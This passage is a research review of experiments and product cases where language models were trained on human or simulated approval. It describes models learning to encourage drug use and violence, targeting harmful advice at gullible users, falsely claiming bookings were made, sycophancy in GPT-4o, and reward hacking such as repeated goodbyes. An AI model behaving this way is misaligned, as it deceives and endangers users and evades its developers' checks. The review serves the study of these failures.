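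Sakabe and colleagues studied what people value in Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny answer to a prompt. Four people rated each of the answers, which came from people and models responding to 200 prompts, from 0 to 4 on six qualities, including novelty, funniness and "empathy" (how relatable the answer is). Among human raters, empathy had the strongest correlation with funniness. The answers with the most votes on the original websites scored 1.1 points higher on empathy than those with the fewest, but only 0.5 points higher on novelty.

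To test whether surprise alone makes an answer funny, the researchers included popular answers paired with the wrong prompts. People rated these 2.4 for novelty, about the same as ordinary answers, but only 0.7 for funniness. This fits Suls's model, because the listener notices the clash but can't resolve it. GPT-4.1 rated the same mismatched answers 2.4 for funniness, nearly as high as the 2.6 it gave the most popular human answers. When Sakabe and colleagues tested models as judges, the models' funniness ratings were most closely linked to novelty. A developer who used such a judge to choose jokes might therefore end up with shocking ones that people don't find funny.

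One prompt asked players to tear up a coupon and say one line. The most popular answer was that a funeral director shouldn't say "See you next time!" The joke is about death and is tactless, but it has no victim, so it could be an example of a benign violation. The study can't show whether a nastier answer would have done better, because the researchers removed discriminatory, violent and sexual material from one of their two sources and didn't ask raters about offence. Raters who enjoyed an answer may also have given it higher marks for everything else.

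### Which groups become the joke

When a model uses people as a source of humour, it targets some kinds of people more than others. Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025) studied this in *Humor as a window into generative AI bias*, which PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases* describes. Research assistants had ChatGPT produce images of everyday activities with DALL-E, then asked it to make each one "funnier". They collected 300 originals and 300 funnier versions.

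Older people, people with high body weight and people with poor eyesight appeared more often in the funnier images, frequently as caricatures. Racial minorities and women appeared less often. In one case that prompted the research, a white man driving a car became an obese man in oversized glasses. Saumure suggests that companies have worked hardest to prevent bias against politically sensitive groups and have neglected other groups, which may explain the pattern.

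None of the original images showed anyone with high body weight, so any change in that group's share had to be an increase. The study covered one system, which was asked to be funny but wasn't trained on anyone's approval. It doesn't show that people preferred the caricatures.

Newer language models show a similar pattern when they choose between jokes. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human players over 4,947 rounds of Cards Against Humanity, a deliberately tasteless party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest of ten cards. Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek chose cards about bodies and bodily functions 31 to 40% of the time, against 21% for people. These four also chose more sexual cards than people did, while GPT-5.2 chose fewer. All five models were less likely than people to choose cards about identity, such as race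 or disability (3 to 5% against 10%), which the researchers think may be due to safety training. A card's subject is only a rough guide to how offensive it is, but these results suggest that trying to be funnier could make a model cruder without making it more hostile to minorities.

### What a decisive test would look like

None of these studies trained a model on human approval of its jokes and then measured offence. Tikhonov and Ivanov came closest to doing the first. Their system wrote 50 candidates for each task and picked one with a predictor trained on people's choices between jokes. The system came first in English and Chinese in a contest where people voted between systems' jokes. Selecting jokes by predicted approval can evidently produce jokes that people like, but votes for the funnier joke don't measure whether the winners were more offensive.

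In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) tried training a model on laughter predicted by another language model. In the main test of the final version, the humour score rose by 0.009, short of the 0.015 target. The signal was also easy to exploit, since adding "Haha!" to a reply typically multiplied the predicted probability of laughter by nearly 600. Larson filtered out such cues, but no human raters checked whether the model had become funnier.

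A decisive test would train one copy of a model on jokes paired with real people's laughter or votes, and a second copy on the same jokes with those reactions shuffled. Any difference between the copies would come from the crowd's taste, not the training process. Both copies would write jokes from ordinary setups that don't invite stereotypes. Separate raters, including members of groups that jokes often target, would judge how offensive the jokes were without knowing which copy wrote them.

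The raters would need to do this at several stages of training, because the explanations predict different trends. If people reward only surprise and its resolution, offensiveness needn't change. If they reward benign violations, a cautious model should become more offensive until its jokes stop seeming harmless to the voters, and then level off. If they enjoy offence for its own sake, offensiveness should keep rising. Repeating the experiment with votes from r/Jokes and from a sample of the general public would show how much the result depends on the audience.

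## Laboratory experiments that train models on approval

Researchers have trained models on approval in several other settings, usually with a second language model playing the audience. A simulated audience is cheap, and no real person receives the harmful advice that a badly trained model may give. But what it rewards depends on its own training and the researchers' instructions, so these experiments are weak evidence of what real crowds reward. They are better tests of whether a model learns to produce whatever its audience rewards. Other experiments use no audience and train models on text that was already popular with real people.

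### Posts, campaign texts and sales pitches

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote social media posts from news articles, campaign texts from politicians' biographies, and sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions. El and Zou prompted the models to get as many likes as possible for the posts, and to stay faithful to the source in all three tasks.

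For each source, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, each of whom chose the version they preferred. Short biographies defined the characters, and the published samples describe Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the version that most characters chose, which amounts to rejection sampling with two candidates. Their second method also trained the model to predict the characters' comments on both versions, because a comment can show which part of a message worked.

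The training made the models more popular with this audience. After training with comments, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of the choices against the original Qwen's, and Llama's won 52.4% against the original Llama's.

El and Zou then had each model write from 1,024 new sources per setting and used GPT-4o to flag several kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the share of texts flagged, averaged over three rounds of checking, with the approximate number of texts in brackets.

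| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Trained on preferred versions | Trained on preferred versions and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented numbers in posts | Qwen | 1.66% (17) | 3.97% (41) | 4.79% (49) |
| Invented numbers in posts | Llama | 7.78% (80) | 6.64% (68) | 5.53% (57) |
| Encouragement of harm in posts | Qwen | 1.60% (16) | 1.69% (17) | 1.86% (19) |
| Encouragement of harm in posts | Llama | 0.98% (10) | 1.24% (13) | 1.37% (14) |
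| Populist language in campaign texts | Qwen | 26.7% (273) | 30.0% (307) | 29.9% (306) |
| Populist language in campaign texts | Llama | 23.0% (236) | 24.5% (250) | 25.0% (256) |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% (9) | 1.43% (15) | 1.27% (13) |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% (23) | 2.41% (25) | 2.60% (27) |

The paper's abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation and a 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behaviour in Qwen's posts. Both figures are correct as relative changes, but the first amounts to about 32 extra posts in 1,024 and the second to about three.

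The largest effect is also about falsehood. GPT-4o flagged a post as disinformation if it contained any number that wasn't in the article. In the paper's example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post. This is a serious error in a news report, but it isn't transgressive content.

Encouragement of harm, such as glamorizing violence or dangerous stunts, is the only behaviour in the table that clearly counts as transgressive. Its increases are too small to distinguish from chance. If training with comments had made no difference, a gap at least as large would turn up about two times in three for Qwen and about two times in five for Llama. GPT-4o also flagged different numbers of the untrained Qwen's posts in its three rounds (15, 20 and 14). In a check against human judgment, it missed four of the ten posts that people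 considered encouragement of harm.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This time encouragement of harm fell in three of the four comparisons. Qwen again invented numbers in about 49 posts after training with comments, but in 24 after training on preferred versions alone.

The repetition also shows roughly how much these rates vary by chance. Before any training on audience feedback, Llama invented numbers in about 80 posts in the first experiment and 60 in the second, so the audience can't explain the difference. Llama's apparent improvement in the first experiment, from 80 to 57, may therefore be mostly noise.

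The most consistent result was an increase in populist language, which occurred in all eight comparisons, covering both models, both training methods and both audiences. GPT-4o checked for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which are ordinary in a campaign. Some of the changes were more hostile. The original model called one candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions accused the "radical progressive left" of assaulting it. This resembles the human posts about political opponents that got extra shares on Facebook and Twitter.

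### What the audience's choices can explain

El and Zou compared each trained model with the original but didn't train a control copy on randomly chosen versions, so fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the changes.

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training doesn't involve anyone's approval. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested models trained on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. After this training, a Mistral model gave more toxic answers to harmful requests, both on average and at the extreme. A Llama model also complied with more harmful requests, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less.

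A short calculation suggests that Qwen's invented numbers were partly a side effect too. Before training, 1.66% of its posts contained one. If it writes two independent posts about an article, the chance that at least one of them contains an invented number is

1 − (1 − 0.0166)² ≈ 3.3%.

Even if the audience had picked the post with an invented number whenever it could, only 3.3% of the preferred posts would have contained one. A model that invented numbers at that rate would do so in about 34 of 1,024 posts. Qwen did so in 41 after training on preferred posts and in 49 after training with comments. Chance could explain the difference between 34 and 41, but the 49 is harder to attribute to the audience's taste alone. The extra training may have made the model less accurate, or the model may have picked something up from the comments.

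The same reasoning shows that this experiment put little pressure on the model toward transgression. Suppose encouraging harm had a correlation of 0.1 with approval, the weak link assumed earlier for best-of-n sampling. Choosing the more approved of two posts would then raise the share that encourage harm from 1.60% to about 1.8%. The observed result was close to that, but an experiment would need far more than 1,024 posts to distinguish such a rise from no change. El and Zou also trained for only one round. A company that kept generating, selecting and retraining would apply much more pressure, and we can't predict the effect of that from their results.

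El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people. For 49 products, 38 participants compared a pitch by the original Llama with one by the version trained with comments. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, nearly the same advantage it had with the simulated customers. El and Zou calculate that chance would produce such a result less than once in 5,000 attempts. Their calculation treats the 925 choices as independent, but each participant made about 24 of them, so the true uncertainty is greater.

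Those participants probably weren't rewarding deception. GPT-4o flagged about 27 of 1,024 pitches from the trained Llama as misleading, compared with 23 before training. Three or four extra misleading pitches can't account for an advantage of six percentage points, so most of it must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. Real readers may also be harder to fool than simulated ones. El and Zou point out that people can draw on outside knowledge and penalize a fabrication, so training on human reactions might reduce the harm.

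A later paper, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), reports that training models only to persuade can produce misaligned behaviour that nobody asked for, and that safeguards can reduce it. Persuasion is related to approval but not the same, since a frightening message may change someone's mind without earning a like.

### Users who reward encouragement of harm

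In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) deliberately created users who reward harmful responses, whereas the audiences in *Moloch's Bargain* had no built-in preference for harm. In one setting, modelled on conversations with a therapist, users describe an urge to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and approve if the chatbot supports it. The experiment therefore takes it as given that the audience rewards transgression, and tests whether a model with safety training will learn to encourage it.

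The researchers used Kahneman–Tversky optimization, a training method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, not a choice between two answers. In each round, they collected conversations with the current model, then trained it to imitate the highest-rated ones and avoid the lowest-rated ones. The chatbot was Llama 3 8B, and language models simulated the users.

Before training, the chatbot behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. One user was a chef who had survived a heroin overdose and was nervous about a food critic's visit. The trained chatbot told him that heroin unlocked his creative genius and that taking a little that night was a great idea. In another setting, where users ask about politics, it learned to agree with them however extreme their views were. When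 asked whether violence is sometimes necessary, it praised Stalin for crushing his opponents and getting results.

These answers are both flattering and transgressive. In another setting, simulated users asked for help with bookings but couldn't see when the booking system failed. They disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them falsely that it had made the booking. Training on approval led to harmful encouragement in one case and polite lies in the other because the simulated users rewarded different things.

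Most people wouldn't give a thumbs-up to advice to take heroin, so in a second experiment Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful advice. The chatbot could also read a short note about each user's history and character. It learned to give harmful advice to the 2% and sensible advice to everyone else.

The paper illustrates this with two versions of a conversation in which a user called Mateo sends the same message about shouting at a colleague and snapping at his wife. When the note describes Mateo as independent, the chatbot praises him for facing the problem and offers to help him find its causes. When the note describes him as gullible, the chatbot tells him to assert his dominance and says his wife should be more submissive.

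An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 90% of ordinary users approve of good advice and 10% approve of harmful advice, while in the vulnerable 2% those figures are 30% and 90%. The overall approval rates are then:

- good advice for everyone: 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 30% = 88.8%
- harmful advice for everyone: 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6%
- harmful advice for the vulnerable users only: 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 90% = 90.0%

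A chatbot that can't tell its users apart earns far more approval by giving good advice, because most users prefer it. Once it can tell them apart, it earns the most approval by targeting harmful advice at the minority who respond well to it. This raises average approval by only 1.2 percentage points, so a developer watching that average might take the change for a routine improvement.

A chatbot that remembers its users can learn what each kind of person rewards. This is an important difference from training on votes by annotators or on a public leaderboard. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

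Standard toxicity tests mostly missed the harm. The researchers used RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how toxic a model's text becomes when it continues a given opening. The original chatbot scored 0.12, which rose to 0.18 when every therapy user rewarded harmful advice and to 0.15 in the political setting. But the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored 0.10, slightly less toxic than the original. The test doesn't include the notes that triggered the harmful advice, and friendly wording can keep a toxicity score low.

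Adding safety training made the harm harder to detect from toxicity scores. When the researchers mixed HH-RLHF data into every training round, at up to three-quarters of the total, the therapy chatbot still encouraged harm at a similar rate, but its toxicity score fell to 0.04. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round. That often helped, but the booking assistant went from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them, which was a subtler way to avoid bad ratings.

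The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers wrote the users' tastes into the instructions. The results show what a model will do if some users reward harmful advice, but not how many real people would reward it. The notes also described the users' character, which made the vulnerable ones easy to find. In follow-up tests where half the users were vulnerable, the chatbot could learn from fainter clues, such as small differences in the first message, though this was slightly harder in some cases. Williams and colleagues didn't use real participants, partly because exposing people to harmful advice would raise ethical problems.

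### Further training on popular tweets

In another experiment, the approval signal came indirectly from real crowds. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four models on tweets. "Brain rot" is a popular term for the mental decline people blame on too much trivial online content.

The researchers started with a million public tweets. They defined "junk" as tweets of fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined, which is a measure of engagement rather than approval. For comparison, they chose tweets of more than 100 tokens that had drawn no reactions. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. The models learned to predict the text of one set or the other, then received the same brief training in following instructions. Unlike *Moloch's Bargain*, this experiment has a control group.

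The researchers tested the models' reasoning, memory for long texts, safety and "personality". They measured personality with a questionnaire about what a model would do in various situations, scoring its choices from 0 to 100 for traits such as psychopathy. To measure safety, they gave the models harmful instructions from the AdvBench set, and GPT-4o rated how far each answer complied. Higher safety scores mean more risk.

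| Model | Psychopathy before | After long, ignored tweets | After short, popular tweets | AdvBench risk before | After long, ignored tweets | After short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 67.0 | 71.2 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 |

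The rise in Llama's psychopathy score is the most startling result, but half of that rise also occurred when the model was trained on tweets that nobody had reacted to. None of the three Qwen models showed a comparable rise. All four models scored higher after training on popular tweets than on ignored ones, by 36 points for Llama and by 1 to 8 points for the others. Qwen3 4B's score fell far below its starting level with both sets of tweets.

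Llama's score didn't rise steadily with the amount of junk either. The researchers mixed the two sets of tweets in different proportions, and the psychopathy score was 39.7 with no junk, 39.3 with 20%, 29.4 with 50%, 74.1 with 80% and 75.7 with 100%. If popular tweets had a steady effect, the half-junk mixture should not have scored lower than the control. The score may be sensitive to small chance differences in training, at least in this model.

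A multiple-choice questionnaire is also weak evidence of what a model writes. A model could choose the callous option in a test and still answer ordinary questions politely. Xing and colleagues measured whether the trained models complied with harmful requests and how they answered questionnaires, but not whether they insulted people or wrote hateful jokes.

They did measure the toxicity of the tweets themselves. The short, popular tweets averaged 0.052 and the long, ignored ones 0.031. Anger and insults were also more common in the popular set, though still rare. This fits the earlier evidence that engagement and hostility are correlated on Twitter, but the two sets differ in length as well as popularity, so the comparison can't show which of the two accounts for the difference.

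### Popularity or brevity

The researchers separated the two factors for Llama by selecting tweets on popularity alone or length alone. They also tried a random sample of tweets and C4, a collection of general web text. Popularity does not appear to explain how the datasets rank by AdvBench risk score.

| Text used for Llama's further training | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|
| Long tweets, whatever their popularity | 61.2 |
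| No further training on raw text | 61.4 |
| Tweets with no reactions, whatever their length | 64.8 |
| Long tweets with no reactions | 68.0 |
| Popular tweets, whatever their length | 71.2 |
| General web text | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 88.8 |
| Short tweets, whatever their popularity | 89.8 |

Popular tweets scored 6.4 points higher than tweets with no reactions, while short tweets scored 28.6 points higher than long ones. Among short tweets, selecting the popular ones added nothing. Popular tweets of any length did less damage than random tweets or general web text.

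Differences of six or seven points may not mean much here. For example, the two sets of long tweets differ by 6.8 points, but the set that excluded popular tweets had the higher risk, which is the opposite of what would happen if popularity caused the harm. The effect of popularity on its own is about the same size. That effect is the experiment's closest test of whether crowd approval makes a model more willing to do harm, and it gives little reason to think so.

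A second definition of junk gave a similar result. GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets into those with substance and those with clickbait, exaggeration or little content. Training on the junk gave Llama a risk score of 84.4, and training on the better tweets gave it 83.8. The junk was more toxic, but training on it didn't make Llama noticeably more compliant either. Training on tweets of almost any quality seems to weaken Llama's refusals, much as training on the ordinary instructions in Dolly did.

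Training on popular tweets did lower the model's accuracy on school science questions that it had to answer step by step. Accuracy was 16.6 percentage points lower than with tweets that had no reactions, while training on short tweets lowered it by 10.0 points relative to long ones. Many of the wrong answers came from the model skipping the reasoning. Selecting text by engagement can therefore damage a model without making it more offensive.

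The damage was hard to undo. Even after training on 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, ten times the usual number in this experiment, Llama's AdvBench risk remained 17.4 points above its original level. All four models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers also tried a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which lost less reasoning ability, but they report no safety or personality scores for it.

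### Approval without the forum's text

A model trained on a site's popular posts learns both what the crowd liked and how people on that site write. Learning how they write can by itself make a model abusive. GPT-4chan, a 2022 language model, learned to imitate posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism and abuse. The forum has no likes or votes, so the model learned to write like 4chan's users without any approval signal.

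*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports a milder case. It compared how a model replied to toxic comments with and without fine-tuning on Reddit text. Without fine-tuning, none of the model's replies to 128 toxic messages crossed the toxicity threshold. With it, 9.9% of replies were toxic when the model couldn't see the user's earlier comments and 7.6% when it could. The model was evidently not just echoing the user it was answering, and the paper attributes the toxicity to the Reddit text. But the experiment only compared training on Reddit text with not training on it, so it can't show whether upvotes played any part.

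*KARMA* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to separating the two influences. The researchers trained a reward model on Reddit karma, the running total of votes that a user's contributions receive, and used it to train generative models in two ways. In one version, the generative model learned only from the reward model's scores, without any Reddit text. In the other, it also trained on the Reddit data.

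Training on the scores alone reduced toxicity and weakened most of the biases the researchers measured, but neither improved consistently when training also included the Reddit text. In this experiment, the crowd's votes pushed most models towards milder language, and training on the crowd's writing worked against that. Someone who tested only the second version might have concluded that Reddit's approval does nothing to reduce toxicity.

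Both versions made the models less accurate on two factual tests. Because accuracy fell even when the models were shown no Reddit posts, *KARMA* attributes the drop to the reward and suggests that pleasing many communities usually means being less strict about facts. Training on one crowd's approval thus reduced transgressive content but increased false content.

One model, LLaMA 8B, didn't follow the general pattern for toxicity or sycophancy. The reward model came from the same family, which may have made it easier for LLaMA to exploit the reward model's errors. The choice of communities also matters, because a reward that works across many parts of Reddit has to suit people with different norms, and a crude insult that is popular in one forum will lose votes in most others.

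## Products trained on the reactions of real users

Several companies have trained their own products on the public's reactions and described what happened. Experiments with simulated audiences can't settle what effect such training has.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold one of its messages to give it a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained the chatbot to earn more hearts. They chose this signal partly because people who gave hearts tended to keep using the chatbot. New users who hearted a ten-percentage-point larger share of messages on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using it in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up clicks was associated with 5% higher odds.

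The researchers collected a million examples from real conversations, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which messages had received one. To check the model, they used it to score ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained directly for hearts. Across the versions, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both learned from expert annotators. The versions differed in the weight of the heart reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

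| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Mistaken refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Per million messages, the three versions would receive about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts. The smaller gain is uncertain. Han and colleagues' 95% range works out at 7 to 187 extra hearts, and it is probably too narrow because they treat every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent dozens. The larger gain is much more certain.

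The most visible change was that the messages became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. The versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. People tend to give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest heart weight sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues call this behavior reward hacking.

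The goodbyes explain little of the gain in hearts, though. The rise from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 21,000 goodbyes per million messages. If each received hearts at twice the usual rate, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Much of the rest may have come from the warmer tone. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionable chat, where warmth matters most.

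This agrees with the earlier bell-curve model, in which rewarding rare enthusiasm can make a generative model more tender as easily as it can make it cruder. One of the answers that the reward model scored highly is written in gangster slang but urges the user to leave the "thug life" behind.

Han and colleagues also found that the heart and safety rewards were negatively correlated. The heart reward model gave lower scores to proper refusals because users, like Arena's voters, seldom reward a refusal. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers left most of the data unfiltered and relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

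Both versions trained on hearts broke the safety rules slightly more often than the version without the heart reward. Chance could easily produce a gap of 1.4 points with 1,000 test prompts, but probably not with 10,000. Tripling the heart weight didn't widen the gap. The evidence that hearts made the chatbot less safe is therefore weaker than the evidence that they made it sweeter. Hearts could have done both, since a chatbot can be charming while it helps with something harmful.

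The training also favoured sweet messages over shocking ones, because the safety reward penalized harmful answers and no reward specifically penalized gushing. Sweet messages therefore had more room to increase, even if users had liked both kinds equally. A heart also signals affection, so a model trained on laughing faces might have changed differently. The safety figures come from prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, so they are weak evidence of how crude the chatbot was in ordinary role-play.

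Training on hearts lowered the helpfulness score of the answers from 1.53 to 1.28. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. The heart reward model was also poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so it did little to prevent false content.

### Clicks on Facebook advertisements

Meta has also trained a model on the reactions of a much larger audience. Its advertising software includes a tool that writes several versions of an advertiser's text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained the tool's model to write text that attracts clicks, as described in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

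The researchers used old advertisements for which businesses had written several texts while keeping everything else the same, including the picture and the target audience. This gave them about 7 million pairs in which one text had a higher click-through rate than the other. They trained a reward model to predict which text had the higher rate, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They included a KL penalty, and also a length penalty because the model otherwise tended to write too much.

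The reward model picked the better text only 57% of the time on pairs it hadn't seen, partly because clicks are noisy. Each text had been shown at least 2,000 times, but with 2,000 displays each, a text with a true click-through rate of 3.3% would get more clicks than one with a true rate of 3.1% only about 64% of the time.

Even this weak signal was useful. In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the new model or an older one that imitated selected advertisements. The new model raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, though the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more variations of their texts. Since Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, some of the gain may have come from giving it more to choose from.

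When the researchers trained the model for longer, its predicted score kept rising but its text became irrelevant or repetitive. They used a second reward model and a small number of human judgments to choose an earlier version of the model. They do not mention shocking or offensive text.

That is only weak evidence that optimizing for clicks doesn't favor shocking text. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure offensiveness, and the setting left little room for it. Businesses wrote all the training texts, and few businesses want to insult their customers. An advertiser with a reputation to protect also had to select each suggestion before Facebook would show it. The model had only one round of training, on records of old advertisements. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of the model's own texts back into training so that it can discover new techniques. That would better test whether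 the model eventually produces provocative text.

### Thumbs-up clicks and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on user approval. It had finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The updated chatbot flattered users, endorsed their doubts and reinforced their negative emotions. To reduce the problem quickly, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

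Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was one of several changes in the update. OpenAI had also altered how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift toward flattery. It doesn't report testing the same update without the clicks, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

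Adding a reward can reduce the influence of the others even when their weights stay the same. In Meta's experiment, the weights for helpfulness and safety never changed, but the reward for hearts rose from 9% of the total weight in the second version to 23% in the third. OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

User preferences seem to have shaped GPT-4o well beyond this one update. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reports that OpenAI asked ChatGPT users to choose between two answers millions of times a day and trained the model on their choices. Versions trained heavily this way before release scored little better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. Evidently, users could like a model more even when it was not noticeably more capable.

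The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about how the company handled the problem. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the newspaper's finding that OpenAI overruled concerns from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone because A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. According to The Decoder, the main signs of success had become daily and weekly return rates, which measure engagement but not necessarily approval.

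The newspaper also described conversations in which ChatGPT endorsed delusions, helped users try to contact ghosts and assisted with suicide plans. Nine people went to hospital and three died. The April update can't have caused all of this, because OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling e-mails in March from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as nobody else had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). These are individual cases, so they also can't show how often ChatGPT made a vulnerable person worse.

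Helping with a suicide plan encourages harm, so it counts as transgressive. Training that rewards agreement can therefore produce transgressive answers even if hardly any users want to be shocked.

In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That suggests users would have disliked the flattery if asked later. Some probably would have, but others stayed devoted to GPT-4o for months. Fortune (2026) describes a small group who begged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not to shut the model down. They were attached to GPT-4o in general, not specifically to the version OpenAI had withdrawn. OpenAI says it considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it now lets people choose a friendlier tone. Waiting longer before asking for feedback might therefore remove flattery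 that users soon tire of, but not the kind they grow attached to.

### Rewarding longer conversations

Companies were optimizing companion chatbots for engagement well before this. Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots playing friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on up to 24 million examples from Chai users' conversations. The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland.

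The simplest version of the reward model predicted whether the user would reply. For each chatbot message, the system generated four candidates and sent the one with the highest score (best-of-4 sampling), without changing the chatbot itself. Selecting messages with reward models like this lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

Irvine and colleagues also used a second signal, users' requests to replace messages they didn't like, and trained a reward model to predict these requests. The table compares systems using each signal with one that had no reward model, over thirty days.

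| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a replacement | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether people would continue made conversations much longer, but avoiding messages they rejected did about twice as much to bring them back. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that people who had very long sessions with Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, had fewer sessions in total. This is only a correlation, and some of those people may have satisfied their curiosity in one session, but it is another reason not to treat a long conversation as proof that the user was satisfied.

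Star ratings were less useful to Chai. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the messages they rated. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%), but one that predicted ratings of at least three stars, and so identified the messages users disliked, raised it by 9.8%.

Training on hearts and training on conversation length distort a chatbot's behaviour in opposite directions. Meta's model learned to say goodbye because people give hearts at the end of a conversation. Chai's scheme counted the last message before the user stopped replying as a failure, even if the user left satisfied, so it favoured chatbots that avoid natural endings.

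Irvine and colleagues report only engagement results, not whether the selected messages were more sexual, violent or manipulative than the rejected ones. Selecting from four candidates is fairly mild pressure and would raise the share of transgressive messages only slightly, given the weak correlation assumed earlier. The correlation could be stronger in role-play, because some people use companion apps for erotic or violent stories, and those stories may simply be longer.

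Later evidence on companion chatbots, including Nie and colleagues' tests of Meta's social characters, is also mostly about engagement. Joint research on ChatGPT by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI comes closer to measuring harm. It found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes. It is unclear which causes which, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But if long use does harm some people, a system that rewards longer conversations will reward some of the use that harms them.

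### Engagement without a live audience

Developers who don't own a large platform can still train on records of how people reacted. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes Walter, a prototype that writes social media posts about news articles. It used a model with only half a billion parameters and engagement figures from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter.

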